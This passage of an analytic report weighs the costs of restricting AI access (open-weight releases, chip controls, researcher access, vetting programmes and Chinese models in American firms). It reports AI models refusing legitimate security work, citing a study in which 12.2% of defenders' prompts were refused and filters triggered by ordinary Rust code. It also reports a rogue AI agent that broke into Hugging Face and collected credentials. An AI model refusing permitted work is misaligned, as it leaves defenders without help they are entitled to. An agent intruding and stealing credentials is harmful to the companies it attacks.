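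Uren's argument is now strong for abilities that GLM-5.3 has, because refusing to help with them adds little protection against someone who can run that model. It is much weaker for newer abilities. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. A provider that keeps updating its restrictions to cover only what the best open-weight models cannot do would still delay access to each new ability by some months.

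Others conclude that governments or developers should limit the release of weights, because users can easily remove refusals and nobody can recall a published model. Three days after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills. In July 2026 the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of research by the analyst firm RedMonk. Nvidia's Jensen Huang then published a letter opposing limits on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week.

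A ban on using open-weight models would burden law-abiding companies and do little to stop criminals, who could keep the copies they had. A ban on publishing them could work only if China adopted it too, because nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Zhipu's two-week delay suggests that some Chinese developers accept the need for caution, but the delay is short compared with the gap of several months between closed and open-weight models.

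Chip controls may already be delaying some Chinese releases. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. It also estimates that the gap could widen to nine months as renting chips and distilling American models become harder. The gap has not yet widened in Raschka's figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 days closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 was, but Moonshot released K3.1 Pro two weeks before the remote-access rule took effect.

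## Surveys and testimony on what restriction costs

Filters, licences and delayed releases also affect people who mean no harm. Most of the evidence of what they lose is testimony. This testimony probably overstates the problem in one way, because satisfied users seldom write about their experience, and understates it in another, because people who give up on a project leave no record.

### Researchers

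In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) classified 66 AI safety papers by how the researchers accessed the models they studied, and interviewed 12 researchers.

| Who wrote the paper | Own organisation's models | API only | Open-source models | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and laboratories (37 papers) | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
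| Universities (18 papers) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

The other 11 papers came from collaborations and one independent author. Bucknall and Trager built their sample from the publications of five AI organisations and papers that cited them. This favours industry, but the difference between the rows is still large.

API access was enough for some work, such as measuring what a model can do. But none of the 44 papers on alignment (making a model behave as its users want) or interpretability (explaining its inner workings) used API access alone. That research often requires retraining the model or examining its internal computations.

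Seven of the 12 interviewees, all at universities, told Bucknall and Trager that they chose projects based on the access they had. Eight complained that they lacked information about the models. In one published case, a researcher explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback, then heard from several credible sources that this was wrong. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common such problems are.

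In 2023, some interviewees found even the best downloadable models too poor to study. That complaint has weakened, because the best ones now trail the frontier by only months. But most universities still cannot afford to run the largest, since the recommended set-up for Kimi K3 costs about $260,000 a month.

Bucknall and Trager recommended research APIs that would keep old model versions available, allow fine-tuning and show the probability of each possible next token. Such an API would meet many research needs without requiring developers to publish the weights. It would also help anyone trying to copy the model, so they would limit some features to trusted researchers.

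Researchers who test safeguards can lose their accounts, because testing means asking for things that a provider's rules forbid. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six developers' policies and interviewed outside researchers, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They cite earlier work which found that four of the six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had suspended accounts used for public-interest research, although suspensions seemed fairly rare. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after their owners tested whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material.

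The legal risk is harder to judge. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue. The Justice Department has said it will not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Harrington and Vermeulen think that prompting a model through an ordinary account is arguably just a breach of the provider's terms, but that the uncertainty is enough to discourage research. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an explicit safe harbour, a promise of legal protection, for good-faith security researchers.

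*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would protect testers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, but only if they follow disclosed rules. This condition matters because a criminal can also claim to be testing safeguards. A researcher who registers a test beforehand gives the provider a record to check. Developers could offer the safe harbour by contract without waiting for a new law.

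Scientists outside AI safety mostly need affordable, ordinary access to a strong model, and providers have responded with free seats and credits. Anthropic, for example, announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific groups. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten such programmes in September 2026. Six did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. The number of seats awarded is therefore weak evidence that a programme works.

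Lavinda, a chemist, also reported that she received a workspace for 25 people and asked her university whether supervised students could use it with public data, a request its policy required even for free tools. Eighteen days later she had an automated ticket but no decision. This is a single request, but it shows that a researcher can have a provider's approval and still be unable to start work. More generous terms from the provider would not have helped her.

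### Security defenders

The most detailed account by a defender is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In July an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems and collected several credentials. To reconstruct the attack, the security team first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The team then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials inside the company, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

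Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in this story, but it added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the intruder was a rogue OpenAI model, so checking customers' identities would not have kept it out.

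Scale AI, which supplies training data, has measured such refusals on a larger sample. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts that student teams typed while defending live systems against professional attackers in an American college competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and overly general answers as refusals.

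| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Securing a system's settings | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Students could analyse logs without any refusals, but Hugging Face could not, probably because it submitted large volumes of real exploit code and newer services have separate classifiers. The three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's services. The ranking of tasks may be less outdated, since malware analysis still requires attackers' vocabulary.

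Campbell and colleagues also found that students who mentioned their authorisation were refused more often, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6% for everyone else. When the team removed those statements, the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model that refuses once may answer the next time. The overall rates imply that only about 140 prompts mentioned authorisation. The highest refusal rate, 50%, was for the prompts, probably about ten, that also contained words such as "exploit".

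Anyone can type a claim into a prompt, so a model should not treat it as proof. Vetting programmes such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's avoid this problem by attaching the proof to the user's account.

Fable 5 drew complaints after its release in June 2026. it-daily's *False Positives* describes developers whose routine work in C, C++ and Rust triggered a switch to a weaker model. Words such as "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in Rust, could set it off. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), one researcher complained that even asking for a code review triggered the switch. Another, Suiche of the security start-up Tolmo, thought it better to start with filters that catch too much and relax them later. Anthropic has since done roughly that with Fable 5.2.

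Refusals may not be defenders' main complaint. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that 78% actively used AI in their security work, up from half a year earlier, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. The main failures were false alarms, difficulty spotting new threats and confident wrong answers. Most respondents presumably spend more time sorting alerts than writing exploits, so the survey is weak evidence about penetration testers, whom the filters affect most.

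Access programmes have clearly helped the defenders they admit, as the discoveries by Project Glasswing's members show. The companies' published figures include much less about applicants who failed or gave up. Anthropic's two-day target for processing applications to its lowest tier is reasonable for planned work but too slow for a company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday, so defenders have to apply before they need access.

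### Users abroad and small companies

Evidence about foreign users comes more from the black market than from surveys. Many buyers of relayed access to Claude are barred only because of their location, and most of the research that Anthropic traced to adversarial states' institutions was ordinary civilian science. The academic papers that Zhang and colleagues linked to unofficial APIs suggest that restriction also puts researchers at risk of publishing results from the wrong model, although some of the researchers may have used those APIs for the lower price.

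Lawful help also tends to exclude people in other countries. Harrington and Vermeulen note that the National AI Research Resource pilot, an American public programme that distributes donated computing and model credits, serves only researchers based in the United States. The June order against Fable 5 went further by restricting people according to nationality, so it applied equally to a Canadian employee of a law-abiding company and a foreign spy.

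The licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries dates only from November. At two weeks old, it is too new for a record of delays or lost contracts, so the evidence for now is the text of the rule and lawyers' predictions about it.

The evidence on small companies consists of providers' conditions and scattered complaints. Anthropic's conditions for penetration testing exclude people who work alone and burden the smallest firms. Anthropic also stores prompts for 30 days, which is awkward for firms whose clients forbid sharing their data, and the alternative is still in trials with much larger companies.

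Running an open-weight model avoids both conditions but costs money. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a firm without expensive chips was defenceless. It probably isn't, because it could rent them. GLM-5.2's 753 billion weights take up about 377 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, so they fit on an eight-chip H100 server. At the price assumed earlier, that server rents for about $1,075 a day. A small firm could afford this during an emergency if somebody there already knew how to set it up. The firm's data would sit on a cloud company's machines, but no model provider's filters would apply.

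### The argument for open weights

Supporters of open weights believe these costs are avoidable. Their fullest joint statement is the letter that Huang published in July 2026, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories accept that the risks are "real and distinct", since nobody can control or easily trace a model after release, but they oppose a ban.

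The main safety argument made by advocates of open models is independent scrutiny. A closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas thousands of people can examine an open one and build protections for it. The universities in Bucknall and Trager's sample relied on open models, which supports this argument. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, adds that safety depends at least as much on the whole system around a model as on the model itself. However, the access that allows scrutiny also lets criminals remove a model's safeguards, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts even though it argues that restriction may undermine safety. A research API would avoid this but allow less scrutiny, and the provider would still choose the researchers.

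The case for open weights seems strongest on privacy. Hugging Face could analyse stolen credentials without sending them to anybody. Providers can let customers store their own records, but a hosted model still has to receive the data to process it. The counterargument is that monitoring led Anthropic to the biology platform, which a private server would have hidden. That is a good reason to monitor a service for the general public, but a weaker reason to monitor a hospital that analyses its own patients' records.

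The letter also presents open models as a way to avoid paying frontier prices for every task. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the congressional commission on relations with China, reports that Chinese laboratories charge far less than their competitors and that Alibaba's Qwen family has the largest model ecosystem on Hugging Face. Only part of the price difference is a cost of restriction, because a closed provider might charge just as much without safeguards, and a developer that has copied another company's model has saved on research.

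The signatories' fourth argument is about concentration of power. They warn that a few closed models are single points of failure controlled by a few companies. The shutdown of Fable 5 a month earlier supports this warning and shows that it applies to governments too. Downloaded copies would have kept working, but users of open weights still depend on whoever trains the next model, and nearly all the strongest open-weight models come from China. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article republished by CNAS, criticises the letter for avoiding any mention of China when the models that alarm officials are Chinese and lack guardrails.

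Both sides have commercial interests. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models would increase Nvidia's chip sales. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell closed models, were not among the original signatories. OpenAI and Google had signed by 3 August, but Anthropic had not.

### Chinese models in American companies

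American companies have been choosing open-weight models in large numbers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, showing that 60% of the tokens requested from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

This figure comes from OpenRouter, whose customers shop around and so may be keener on cheap models than most businesses. It also leaves out every model that a company runs itself. The share of spending could be much smaller than the share of tokens. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and if all of them did, that 60% of tokens would account for less than 5% of the spending.

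A 20 November report by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China, presents their seven-month investigation of three companies that use Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built the main model of its Cursor programming tool on one of Moonshot's. The companies gave similar reasons for using these models, including performance, price and the freedom to adapt them. Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open weights with the limits of closed models.

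Three well-known users cannot represent American business, but the committees obtained documents and briefings from them, which are better evidence of motives than public statements. Low cost and flexibility explain the users' choices more than refusals or identity checks do. Restriction mattered mainly because customers could not download and adapt the closed models.

The chairs concluded that this reliance threatens national security. Their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They worry that Beijing is using low prices to create dependence, and that normal security checks may miss dangerous behaviour. Uren found the argument about security checks "a bit handwavy", because it applies to any AI system. He was reassured that DoorDash treats all model output as untrusted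 and checks that nobody has altered the model files. Those checks would catch a tampered download, but would be less useful against a model whose original developer had trained it to write subtly insecure code.

Dependence on Chinese models is the more convincing worry, and the chairs accept that American suppliers have contributed to it. In July, the House Committee on Homeland Security said companies and cyber defenders face a choice between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the chairs found no American open-weight model with the price and performance the market demands. They proposed a national initiative to build one with public computing power. This could reduce dependence on China, but the model's safeguards would be as easy to remove as those of a Chinese open model.

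Political pressure may change companies' behaviour before any law does. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, so it also had a commercial reason to switch.

### What opinion surveys cover

Opinion research offers little direct evidence on whether governments should license models or limit open release. Bucknall and Trager cite a 2023 survey of experts in AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% supported pre-release risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Supporters of open weights could agree with all three, since a developer can test a model before publishing it. The survey also did not cover the general public.

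The open letters on Fable 5 and on open weights are no substitute for a poll, because only people who agree sign them. A poll would also need to tell respondents how restrictions would affect them, because many people might support identity checks for a model that can write exploits but object to showing a passport to use it.
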